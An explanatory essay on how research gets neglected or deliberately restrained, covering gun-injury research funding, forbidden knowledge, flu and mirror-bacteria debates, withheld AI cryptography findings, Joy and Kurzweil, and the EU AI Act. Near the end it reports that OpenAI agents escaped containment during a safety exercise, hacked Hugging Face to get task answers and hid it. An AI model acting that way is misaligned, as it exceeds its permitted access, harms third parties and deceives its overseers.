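Spending figures alone do not prove neglect, because they do not show how much illness each disease causes or how likely more research is to help. Spending can also fall because research has succeeded. Impact Global Health attributes the decline in funding for pneumonia and meningitis vaccines to the launch of working products. The low commercial return is better evidence of neglect, because it would keep companies away even from promising research.

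These treatments are missing because many companies and governments separately decided to work on something else, not because any of them decided that the world should do without them. A determined funder can partly make up for this, and the Gates Foundation supplied 83 per cent of philanthropic spending in 2023. Patients can also help. Associations for people with rare diseases drew medical and political attention to conditions that mainstream research had long ignored.

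### Four tests

Four tests help to separate neglect from restraint:

1. Was the option visible to those who could have pursued it?
2. Did anyone decide against it?
3. Did they give a reason at the time?
4. Could an identifiable person or body have reversed the outcome?

If the answer to all four questions is yes, and whoever decided also had some reason to want the technology, the case counts as restraint. The eel fishery of Lough Neagh in Northern Ireland is a clear example. Since the 1960s its rules have allowed only hand-drawn nets, because powered nets would deplete the stocks.

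| Case | Visible? | Decision? | Reason? | Reversible? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered nets on Lough Neagh | Yes | Yes | To protect the eels | Yes | Restraint |
| US solar research under Reagan | Yes | Yes | A preference for fossil fuels | Yes | Deliberate, but restraint only if the government still saw value in it |
| West Indian plants that end pregnancy | To a few Europeans | Probably not | None known | By no one in particular | Neglect |
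| Chlorine substitutes before 1990 | Barely | No | No | Only slowly | Neglect |
| Treatments for diseases of the poor | Yes | Many separate ones | Usually lack of profit | In part | Mostly neglect |

The second test matters most, because there is no restraint unless someone decided to hold back. The decision can still count as restraint if the decider kept the reason secret.

### The Dickey Amendment

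American research on gun injuries is harder to classify. In 1996 Jay Dickey, a Republican congressman from Arkansas, added a provision to the federal spending bill with the National Rifle Association's support. It barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, from using any of its funds "to advocate or promote gun control". Congress also cut the CDC's budget by exactly the amount the agency had set aside for gun-injury research, which was $2.6 million according to The Verge Today.

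The amendment did not forbid research, but according to *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research*, people read it as a ban, and federally funded research on gun injuries effectively halted. By 2011 similar language also applied to the NIH.

The gun industry disputes this account. TheBlaze's *Congress spending deal includes millions for the feds to research gun violence* quotes its trade association, the National Shooting Sports Foundation, as saying that the CDC "was never barred from any such research" and had not stopped doing it. The association is right about the law, but *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* found that publications in the clinical, life and social sciences fell for about a decade from the late 1990s or early 2000s.

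The halt did not extend to every federal agency either. *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research* notes that the National Institute of Justice, part of the Justice Department, kept funding gun studies. These focused on deterrence and criminal investigation, whereas public health researchers more often look for ways to prevent violence by changing social conditions. The federal funding that nearly vanished for two decades was therefore for the public health approach.

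Clarifying the law did not restore the funding. In January 2013, after the Sandy Hook school shooting, President Obama directed the CDC and other agencies to study gun violence. The NIH funded a few projects, but when Obama asked Congress for $10 million for the CDC, Representative Jack Kingston said he would oppose it (Beckett, 2014, *Republicans Say No to CDC Gun Violence Research*). In 2018 Congress confirmed that the CDC could do such research. The agency's director replied that it was ready if Congress provided additional funding, according to *Here Are the Gun Violence Research Projects the CDC Is Funding*, by Giffords, a group that campaigns against gun violence. A spending package signed in December 2019 provided $25 million for the CDC and the NIH to share, according to Marketplace's *Congress is funding gun violence research again* (2020).

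### Restraint, neglect or intimidation?

The answer depends on whose conduct is in question. Congress knew about the option, decided against it and later reversed that decision. Its stated reason covered only advocacy, but the cut matched the research budget so exactly that it suggests the research was also a target. Congress used funding to stop other people's work, and its decision was restraint only if the majority also saw value in that work.

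The CDC had reason to want the research and remained legally free to do it, but it held back, presumably because officials took the budget cut as a warning. "Intimidation" describes this best. Frickel et al. found that researchers in other fields also avoid topics after seeing colleagues attacked. The delay after 2018 shows that a misreading of the law was not the whole problem, but not whether fear or lack of money mattered more.

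Among younger researchers, neglect gradually replaced intimidation as the reason for not studying gun injuries. *Shirtsleeves to shirtsleeves in three research generations* compares investigators to businesses, in that grants pay for trainees, who help produce publications, which help win more grants. Without grants, there are fewer people to train the next generation. A student who chose another subject in 2005 may never have considered gun injuries.

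The funding is again in doubt. According to COSSA, President Trump and the House of Representatives both proposed giving the CDC's programme nothing for the 2026 budget year, but the final law provided $12.5 million each for the CDC and the NIH. The law also kept the Dickey Amendment. Guns kill more than 40,000 Americans a year, more than 1% of all US deaths, while the NIH's $12.5 million is less than 0.03% of its budget. The comparison is rough, because the NIH can also support gun research from its other funds.

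Meanwhile, the CDC has lost many of the people who would do the work. Its injury centre had about 250 staff in October 2025, down from roughly 700 at the start of the year, according to an anonymous source in Axios' *CDC cuts put injury tracking and prevention in limbo* (2025). David Hemenway, an injury researcher at Harvard, expects the cuts to have a "far worse" effect than the earlier halt because they affect research on all injuries (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Gun violence and injury prevention efforts stymied by federal funding cuts*).

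Private funding is shrinking too. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *RAND ends 2 gun violence research initiatives* (2026) reports that the research organisation RAND has ended two gun-research initiatives, one of which had put more than $33 million into 74 projects. A state-funded centre in New Jersey raised its grants from about $700,000 a year to $1.1 million, which is far too little to fill the gap.

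On 9 June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee advanced a bill for 2027 that would end the dedicated funding, a cut of $25 million according to Giffords' *House Republicans advance bill to defund critical gun violence prevention programs* (2026). The Senate had postponed its own bills indefinitely. These cuts are easier to classify than the long halt after 1996, because the option is visible and the decisions are public. Stolberg's *Trump administration guts efforts to prevent gun violence, suppressing reports* (2026) describes a change of philosophy, from prevention towards policing and the seizure of illegal weapons, which makes the cuts deliberate but not necessarily restraint.

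### Neglect that serves an interest

Sociologists can object that the four tests are too lenient on powerful people. Those who benefit from a gap in knowledge may not need to decide anything, because the gap will persist if they leave it alone. They may also influence which options other people notice. Frickel and colleagues call this "mobilization of bias" and suggest that some research possibilities go unmentioned until a challenger names them. If so, an option can fail the visibility test because of the interests that the test is meant to reveal. The historians Galison and Proctor make a similar point in *How Industry Weaponizes Science and Sows Doubt to Serve Their Agenda*, saying of the areas that science leaves unlit that "sometimes that darkness is deliberately kept dark."

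The objection is partly right. Neglect can benefit somebody, and it becomes deliberate once people who know about a gap act to preserve it, as industry did in the 1990s when it fought the proposal to develop chlorine substitutes. But benefiting from neglect does not prove that someone intended it. The case against the tobacco companies rests on their own memos, and Howard's account of chlorine contains no comparable evidence for the decades before the campaign.

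Neglect can also persist when no one is obviously to blame. Sahra Gibbon, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, studied a leading British breast cancer charity through more than 45 interviews. Research into environmental causes of the disease remained marginal, but few of the women who raised money for the charity wanted to influence what it studied. Several thought scientists should decide.

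## The view that some knowledge should not be sought

Some research has not been done because people decided that nobody should do it. The knowledge it would have produced is often called forbidden knowledge. In *Forbidden Knowledge*, Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011) define this as knowledge "considered too sensitive, dangerous, or taboo to produce". The term can also cover findings that people think are too dangerous to publish or use.

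Almost everyone accepts limits on research methods, such as the rule against experimenting on people without their consent. People disagree about whether what a study might find can ever be a good reason not to do it.

### Not seeking, not publishing and not using

People can choose not to seek knowledge, not to publish some or all of what they learn, or not to use it. Germany chose not to seek it in 1990, when it banned genetic research on human embryos. For publication, a US advisory board on biosecurity drafted a scale of measures in 2007, from adding an explanation of the research to a paper, to cutting sensitive details or showing them only to qualified experts, to not publishing at all. Sweden chose not to use what it knew when it learned a good deal about designing nuclear weapons but never built one.

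A finding is harder to control than a machine. South Africa could dismantle its six nuclear bombs and show inspectors the results, but a finding is easy to copy, and nobody can take back the copies. Its uses are also hard to predict. Few people in the 1960s expected research on bacterial enzymes to give biologists their main tool for cutting and splicing DNA. Ian Wilmut wanted to reproduce farm animals with valuable genes, such as sheep with medical proteins in their milk, but the work that produced Dolly the sheep also brought human cloning closer.

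Researchers sometimes do not foresee a dangerous result. In 2001 an Australian team reported that it had altered the mousepox virus and accidentally made it able to overcome vaccination, which might help someone do the same with smallpox. A rule against trying to make vaccine-resistant viruses would not have stopped the team, because it was not trying to make one. Once the researchers had the result, they could only choose whether to publish it.

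### Kitcher's argument, premise by premise

In *Unacceptable Images*, the opening chapter of *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher describes the "scientific faithful", who believe that knowledge is valuable in itself, that society is responsible for how people use it, and that scientists should therefore be free to ask what they like. He thinks even they would make an exception if someone could show that cooking broccoli, bananas and bluefish in the right proportions caused an explosion bigger than Hiroshima. But they would add that real research is almost never like that, because its consequences are unpredictable.

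Later in the book Kitcher argues that some much more ordinary research should not go ahead either. He imagines a group whose members are worse off than the rest of society, partly because people used to believe that they were naturally inferior. Few people still say so in public, but some believe it. Scientists now propose to test the hypothesis that members of the group are naturally less suited to some desirable role. The argument has five premises:

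- (a) If the evidence seems to support the hypothesis, the old belief will partly return. If the evidence seems to refute it, the remaining prejudice will hardly shrink.
- (b) If the old belief returns, the group's lives will get worse, through cuts to social programmes and open contempt. If prejudice does not shrink, the research will bring them no notable benefit.
- (c) People will give the hypothesis a higher probability than reliable methods would.
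- (d) The evidence will very probably be indecisive, so that reliable methods would give the hypothesis a probability of about 0.5.
- (e) The bias is so strong that most people will treat such evidence as making the hypothesis almost certain.

Kitcher adds the moral principle that people should not do things likely to harm those who are already worse off. It follows that they should not do the research.

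Let *q* be the chance that society comes to accept the hypothesis, and *L* the harm to the group if it does. The group gains nothing if the research goes the other way, so the expected effect on it is −*qL*. Premises (c) to (e) make *q* large, but the effect is negative for any *q* above zero, so (a), (b) and the moral principle would be enough to condemn the research. Premises (c) to (e) matter because they make the harm the result of a mistake. Without them, the argument would also rule out research that was likely to reach a well-supported answer.

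Kitcher strongly suspects that some research on racial and sex differences meets all five conditions. His evidence for (c) to (e) is historical. From the skull measurers of the nineteenth century onwards, one claim of natural inequality after another won wide acceptance until critics discredited it, and then a new version appeared. He has less evidence for (a) and (b), and says that establishing them would take a lot of detailed sociological work. This is a serious gap, because the whole expected loss comes from those two conditions.

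Galileo's opponents could have used a similar argument against him. Kitcher replies that Galileo and Darwin contradicted what almost everyone around them believed, so the bias was against their conclusions. Someone who claims to have found a racial difference in intelligence contradicts what people say officially but agrees with what many privately think. The distinction is good, but it depends on knowing what people privately think, which is hard to measure and may change.

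Another objection is that exceptions would weaken the general practice of free inquiry, which does more good than any one ban. Kitcher would abandon research only when the harm is clear and favour free inquiry in all other cases. Aikin and Talisse, who find his proposal inadequate, point out that research programmes need money and people committed in advance, often for many years. Both would be hard to get for a programme that might have to stop whenever its expected social effects turned bad. *Two Millian Arguments* suggests another remedy, based on the philosopher Helen Longino's account of knowledge as the product of free critical dialogue. If criticism worked as she describes, it might correct the bias and leave no reason to restrict the research.

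Kitcher opposes a legal ban because he expects it to do more harm than the research. People would assume that the government was hiding an unpleasant truth, and the researchers could present themselves as heirs of Galileo. He doubts that withdrawing public funds would work any better. He also doesn't expect scientists to stop voluntarily, since the ones attracted to such research are the least likely to accept his premises. He even worries that explaining the argument in public could be counterproductive. He concludes that the research is wrong but that he knows of no good way to stop it, and he recommends studying when open debate works and when it fails.

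Kitcher was apparently less cautious in a 1997 paper and a 2011 book where, according to Mercer's *Why Scholars Won't Research Group Differences*, he also wanted universities to actively discourage such research. His 2001 book says that the argument cannot support public discouragement.

### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, is worried about harm from true information, whereas Kitcher is worried about people believing things that the evidence doesn't support. Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

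Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by how the information spreads, and *Types of information hazards* collects his definitions. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or the blueprint of a thermonuclear bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to facts or ideas that are already "known", because people who had overlooked them may take an interest.

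The type of hazard affects which restraint is likely to work. An editor can cut a genetic sequence from a paper and leave the rest, but cannot do the same with a dangerous idea when the paper is about that idea. Attention hazards pose a problem for advocates of restraint because a public warning can create one.

Bostrom's paper is a taxonomy, and calling something an information hazard does not settle whether to suppress it. That depends on how much harm and how much good the information could do, and how soon someone else would find it. If a rival is going to publish the same result next month, withholding it prevents at most a month of harm.

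### The case for free inquiry

The main argument for leaving research unrestricted is that nobody can predict where it will lead. This uncertainty can make a line of research look dangerous, but it also makes it hard to know what benefits a ban would prevent. A ban can even block a solution to the problem that prompted it. Research on dangerous microbes may help terrorists, but it is also the most likely source of new treatments and tests for the diseases they might spread. Research on embryos, which many people oppose because it destroys them, has suggested ways to obtain stem cells without destroying any.

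Another argument against limiting science comes from history. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who wanted some limits, admitted in 1979 that past constraints had been "the work of bigots and charlatans". His examples ranged from the Inquisition to Lysenko, the Soviet agronomist whose followers suppressed genetics.

Even people who want to forbid some research have reason to distrust the law as a way of doing it, because legislators often write such laws badly. After Dolly the sheep was cloned, members of at least 26 US state legislatures introduced bills against human cloning, which defined it in at least 14 different ways. Bills in five states used a definition that seemed to cover the birth of identical twins but missed the technique that had produced Dolly. In 2004 voters in Mendocino County, California, passed a measure on genetically modified organisms that wrongly defined DNA as a "complex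 protein".

Laws also apply only within their own jurisdictions, and some stem cell researchers moved to countries or states that welcomed their work. International agreement is hard to reach even when countries share a goal. At the United Nations, every country that took a position favoured a ban on cloning to produce babies, but the attempt to agree on one failed because countries disagreed about whether to ban cloning for medical research too.

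A bad law can be hard to get rid of. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists thought such substances were rare at the time, but they soon learned that about half of all chemicals might cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Congress did not update the law until 1996.

These are good reasons to keep legal bans few and narrow. They are weaker as a defence of any particular experiment, since flaws in a ban on cloning do not show that cloning is safe. The food law shows how slowly Congress corrects itself, but because it regulated products, it does not show that laws about research are unusually bad. Critics of bans usually prefer codes of conduct, pressure from colleagues and limits on publication. These alternatives also have problems, which are harder to see because the restrictions do not have to be written down.

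### What scientists avoid without being told

Joanna Kempner, Clifford Perlis and Jon Merz asked scientists what they would not study. After ten pilot interviews, Kempner interviewed 41 American academics in 2002 and 2003, usually by telephone for 30 to 45 minutes. The interviewees were ten sociologists, nine microbiologists, nine drug and alcohol researchers, six neuroscientists, six industrial psychologists and one computer scientist. The team picked most of them at random from the ten top-ranked universities in each discipline, and found the drug and alcohol researchers through a database of federal grants.

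The team published its first results in *Science* in 2005. Half of the scientists felt constrained by formal limits, according to CBS News, and more than half said informal or unspoken rules affected what they studied and how. Bioethics Today's *What Scientists Will Not Touch?* reports that about 42 per cent described public censure of their own work.

Kempner and colleagues describe how scientists learn the informal rules from stories about people who got into trouble. Some of the stories are famous, such as the one about Stanley Milgram, whose volunteers thought they were giving a stranger electric shocks. Others circulate only within one department. A drug researcher said that it would be "unwise" to study controlled drinking for alcoholics in the United States, although researchers elsewhere often did so. He knew of a colleague who had lost state funding for such a study and left the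 field. The most common constraint was the expectation of punishment.

Most of the same scientists defended free inquiry in principle, with 28 of the 41 agreeing that scientists have a responsibility to seek and report the truth whatever its ethical or social implications. But 23 agreed that society has the right to limit what scientists study and how, so at least ten must have agreed with both statements. Most seem to have reconciled the two by accepting limits only on methods. While 36 thought a journal should reject a paper if the researchers had collected the data unethically, just two thought it should reject one because the results clashed with social norms.

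The study is small and could be wrong in either direction. Only 43 per cent of those approached took part, and they knew that the subject was forbidden knowledge, so people with a grievance may have been keener to talk. But everyone in the sample had a successful career, so the study missed people whom controversy had driven out of science. The comparison between formal and informal limits is also based on the number of people affected, not the amount of research lost, and one law that closes a whole field could prevent more work than many private worries.

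Even so, the interviews weaken the argument that informal norms are a gentler substitute for law. People can read, challenge and repeal a statute, but nobody voted for the rule against studying controlled drinking, and a young researcher would find it hard to learn who could lift it. Much of this avoidance looks more like the intimidation of gun researchers at the CDC than like deliberate restraint.

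### Flu papers and mirror bacteria

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people.

The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether the teams should publish. In December 2011 the board recommended publication only if the journals removed key details of the methods. "Responsible" scientists could then receive those details separately. The plan failed because nobody found a practical and legal way to decide which scientists qualified and send the details only to them. In the spring of 2012 a divided board supported publishing both papers in full, and they appeared that year. The scientists had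 paused their experiments in the meantime.

Supporters of publication pointed out that laboratories monitoring flu in birds wanted to know which mutations to look for, and that a censored paper would leave these out. The board could not easily answer this argument, because the same data were both the hazard and part of the defence. By the time the board became involved, the viruses also already existed and several people knew how to make them. A decision not to seek the result would have been simpler to carry out, but the scientists would have had to make it before they knew what they would find.

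The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export permit before he sent his final manuscript to *Science* in the United States, treating the paper much like a shipment of goods.

In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists called in *Science* for nobody to create mirror bacteria, which they thought were at least a decade away. Many molecules of life have a "handedness", like gloves. Known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria recognise their targets largely by shape, so a mirror bacterium might escape them and spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists recommended that funders not support attempts to make one unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

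Some of the group had reason to want the technology. Kate Adamala, for example, had worked towards a mirror cell before she gave up the goal. The group did not object to mirror molecules, which could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

Publishing such a warning is an attention hazard, and the group published a technical report of nearly 300 pages alongside it. The risk was probably worth taking, because no one could yet act on the idea, while funders and other scientists could respond to the warning at once. A competent laboratory, by contrast, could have used the dangerous details in the flu papers immediately.

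In 2025 scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss the risks of mirror life and where to set limits. One hard case is the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery that cells use to build proteins. It would make mirror drugs easier to produce, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror bacterium. A limit on only the finished organism would leave anyone free to acquire almost all the knowledge needed to make it, while a limit on the ribosome would give up some of the medical benefits.

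### The cryptography findings of 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, faced a similar choice about mathematics when their researchers, testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had promptly told the US government and were consulting it closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public.

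OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately sought this knowledge about cryptography and then withheld it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that they have restricted access to the research. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which both protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, had asked the companies to pause their cryptography research. The companies' statement did not announce a pause.

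Withholding the details makes more sense here than it did for bird flu, because people don't need them to protect themselves. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind of encryption designed to resist quantum computers, so banks and websites only need to know that they should switch. The two companies plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

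Even without details, the announcement alerted rivals and criminals that there were weaknesses to find. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their statements. Outsiders also cannot check how serious the weaknesses are, or whether the few people who know about them will refrain from using them.

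The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues for disclosing weaknesses carefully but against slowing the research that finds them. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed, so stress-testing makes cryptography stronger. She adds that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If American companies stopped looking, others could still find the weaknesses, and defenders would have less warning.

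Her argument is a strong one against choosing not to seek knowledge, but it still allows people not to publish what they find. It works best when a flaw already exists and people can repair it. It would be much weaker for mirror bacteria, which pose no danger until someone creates them.

A few months earlier, in July, Anthropic had published similar work openly. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was still choosing its new ones. The two cases suggest a workable rule of publishing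 attacks on systems that nobody relies on yet and withholding attacks on systems in use until people have had time to replace them.

### Can knowledge be lost?

In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), the sociologists Donald Mackenzie and Spinardi called the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented "largely wrong". They accept that textbook physics will not disappear short of a social catastrophe. But building a bomb also takes tacit knowledge, which is skill that people cannot fully write down, like riding a bicycle. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of explicit knowledge, the opposite of tacit knowledge, as information that people can put into "words or symbols" and so store and copy. Tacit knowledge exists only in people and is lost when they die unless they have trained successors.

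Their evidence comes from attempts to copy the first American bomb. Physicists had expected the design work to be easy, so Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists, with Stalin's full support, still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

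The Soviet delay is weaker evidence of a lack of skill than it looks, because much of the effort went into producing plutonium in a country that the war had devastated, as Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. A better test would measure how long each country took to build a working bomb once it had enough material.

The obvious counterexample is an American experiment in the 1960s, in which the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* recounts that they succeeded. However, their design stayed on paper, and the skills that Mackenzie and Spinardi have in mind are largely those needed to turn a design into a working weapon. The students also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the scientists of the Manhattan Project had not known, and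 that knowledge is explicit and almost impossible to lose.

Mackenzie and Spinardi think that people willing to take short cuts could still build a crude bomb reasonably quickly, as South Africa to some extent did. The knowledge needed for advanced weapons is easier to lose. American designers told them that even computer programs of up to a million lines could not replace human judgement, and in 1995 the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, accordingly treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of making disarmament hard to reverse, along with breaking up the materials and institutions that sustain the weapons.

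Whether people can lose forbidden knowledge by no longer using it depends on how much of it they can write down. Making a dangerous virus takes laboratory skill as well as a genetic sequence, so a field that stopped such work for a generation might lose some of the ability. A mathematical method for breaking encryption can be written down almost completely. Once someone publishes it as a working program, people can use it without understanding it, so even a long pause in research would not remove the ability.

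## Whether to restrain whole fields, applications or capabilities

People who agree that a technology is dangerous can still disagree about how broadly to restrict it. Some would give up whole lines of research. Others would forbid only the dangerous applications, and still others would stop any system above a certain level of capability, whatever its purpose. This disagreement can prevent any restraint at all, as it did when the United Nations tried to ban human cloning.

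### Joy's case for giving up lines of research

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known case for restraining whole fields in an article in Wired (2000). He worried that genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) might all produce things that copy themselves. An engineered germ or a tiny machine that escaped from a laboratory could spread without anyone's help, so a single accident might destroy the biosphere.

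Joy thought these technologies would be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Governments had developed the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction largely in their own laboratories, and a nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which somebody has to mine and refine. Companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and anyone could copy the ideas behind them. The first nuclear test was a large and difficult last step, but the breakthrough to self-replication could come suddenly and without warning.

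Joy rejected defences as a solution. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would fight dangerous replicators. Joy answered that it might attack the biosphere itself. He thought defences in general would come too late, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop. He concluded that the only realistic option was to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

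His main precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The United States had realised that these weapons took enormous effort to create but that hostile states and terrorists could then easily copy them, so it was safer not to create them. The same reasoning applies to any discovery that is much easier to steal than to make.

However, the precedent supports a narrower conclusion than the one Joy drew from it. The United States gave up biological weapons but continued biological research. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so a microbe that is illegal in a bomb can be legal in a vaccine laboratory. Restricting biology by purpose in this way is closer to what Joy's critics wanted.

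Joy may not have wanted to close whole fields either. He thought rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing, and he described his main concern about genetics as "narrower", namely that someone might create a plague. But he did not say which research in each field should stop, so it is hard to say what people would have given up under his proposal.

If Joy did mean whole fields, his proposal would have meant giving up a lot. He thought it quite likely that molecular "assemblers", machines that build things atom by atom, would become possible within 20 years. Nobody has built a general-purpose one, and Maas's Verfassungsblog essay calls Joy's understanding of the risks "in some ways outdated". A precaution can still be sensible if the danger never arrives, but this one would have meant giving up the field that produced the fatty particles that carry genetic material into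 cells in the most widely used Covid-19 vaccines in Europe and America.

### Kurzweil's narrower line

The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied to Joy a few months later in *Promise and Peril* (2000). He shared Joy's fears and had helped to prompt them, and he often defended Joy against people who thought self-replicating machines were impossible. But he disagreed with Joy about how broad the restraint should be.

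Kurzweil thought nobody could give up nanotechnology as a whole because it results from a trend towards smaller parts that runs through all of technology, and many unconnected groups pursue it for different reasons. He also thought that giving up broad fields would deny treatments to millions of people with cancer and other diseases, and would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise.

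He proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. His main example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, that nanotechnologists should not develop physical entities that can replicate themselves in a natural environment. Another was a ban on replicating machines that carry their own instructions. Under a design called the "Broadcast Architecture", each machine would have to get its instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them. Biology has no such safeguard, because known living things carry their own instructions.

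A simple inequality helps show where Joy and Kurzweil disagree. Let *p* be the chance that a line of work leads to a catastrophe, *H* the harm if it does, *B* the benefit of the work, and *r* the fraction of the risk that a prohibition would remove. The prohibition is worthwhile if *rpH* > *B*. Joy emphasises *H*, which for him includes human extinction, so even a small *p* could justify a large sacrifice. Kurzweil emphasises *B*, and his point about driving work underground concerns *r*. If only responsible people obey the prohibition, *r* could be close to zero, or negative if they would otherwise have built the defences.

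*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, another reply to Joy, makes the same point about *r*. Nuclear weapons spread even though they are relatively easy to detect, so the essay expresses doubt that anyone could stop every company, government and hidden group from working on less visible technologies. It argues that trying to force them would produce a "frightening dystopia". But it concedes that the fine-grained approach reduces the danger only among people willing to follow it. Kurzweil's proposal therefore has the same weakness as Joy's, though its other drawbacks are much smaller.

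Kurzweil's argument also has an internal problem. He agrees with Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, that the benefits and risks of technology are deeply entangled, and quotes him as saying that people cannot discard the bad parts and keep the good ones. If that were entirely true, fine-grained relinquishment would be impossible. Kurzweil needs the weaker claim that fields are entangled but some dangerous products can be separated from them. Self-replication in the wild is a good candidate, since most useful products of nanotechnology work without it.

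He cites computer viruses as evidence that society can cope with the remaining danger. He estimates that they do much less than 0.1 per cent as much damage as computers and networks do good. He answers the objection that computer viruses do not kill people by saying that society would respond far more strongly to something that did. But Joy was worried about a single failure that nobody could recover from, and an average over many small failures provides little evidence about that risk.

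The narrow restriction also makes cheating easier. An inspector enforcing a ban on all nanotechnology would only have to find a nanotechnology laboratory, but one enforcing the Foresight guideline would also have to learn what the laboratory's machines could do. Joy himself wrote that verification gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to distinguish from legitimate work. A narrow restriction keeps more of a technology's benefits than a broad one, but it lets people relabel forbidden work as something else. Inspectors may also detect the danger only after the forbidden feature exists.

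### Forbidden uses in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a good example of restraint at the level of applications. As adopted in 2024, its Article 5 prohibits eight practices, and the prohibitions have applied since February 2025:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that distort their behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm;
- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation in the same way;
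- scoring people on their social behaviour, where this leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits;
- building face-recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- sorting people by their biometric data to infer such things as race, religion or sexual orientation;
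- identifying people at a distance in public places in real time for law enforcement, with exceptions such as searches for missing persons.

Nearly all of the Act's prohibitions depend on who uses a system and for what purpose. Software that reads emotions from faces is illegal in a job interview but may be legal in market research, subject to other rules. The Act therefore keeps most of the benefits of face analysis, and a developer can usually tell from a product's purpose whether it is forbidden.

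Emotion recognition also shows how relabelling could work. The Act does not count physical states such as pain or fatigue as emotions, so that a system can warn a tired driver. An employer who wanted to know which workers were bored or resentful could buy a "fatigue monitor" that measured much the same facial movements. Regulators would have to check what the system inferred rather than rely on its name.

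Restricting a technology by purpose does little against dangers that nobody intends. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. No sensible list of forbidden applications would include safety exercises.

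### Capability thresholds

Such cases are the best argument for restraining capabilities. A general-purpose AI system has no single application, and the same model may help one user write a novel and another break into a bank. The owner's good intentions offer little protection if someone steals the model or it acts in ways the owner did not foresee. A capability threshold is based on what a system can do, so it covers misuse, theft and accidents without restricting weaker systems.

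AI companies have written thresholds of this kind into their safety frameworks. OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. For example, a model reaches High if it could give people with basic training meaningful help to create a known biological threat. Under the framework, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

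Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* lists AI companies' promises about what they would do if safeguards were missing. In 2025 OpenAI said it would "halt further development" and Meta said it would "stop development". Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause the scaling of its models or delay their deployment, but gave up the unconditional form of that promise when it revised its policy in February 2026. Sanders and his co-sponsor, Representative Greg Casar, argue that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep its promise. The promises are also hard to check, because each company sets its own thresholds and can change them.

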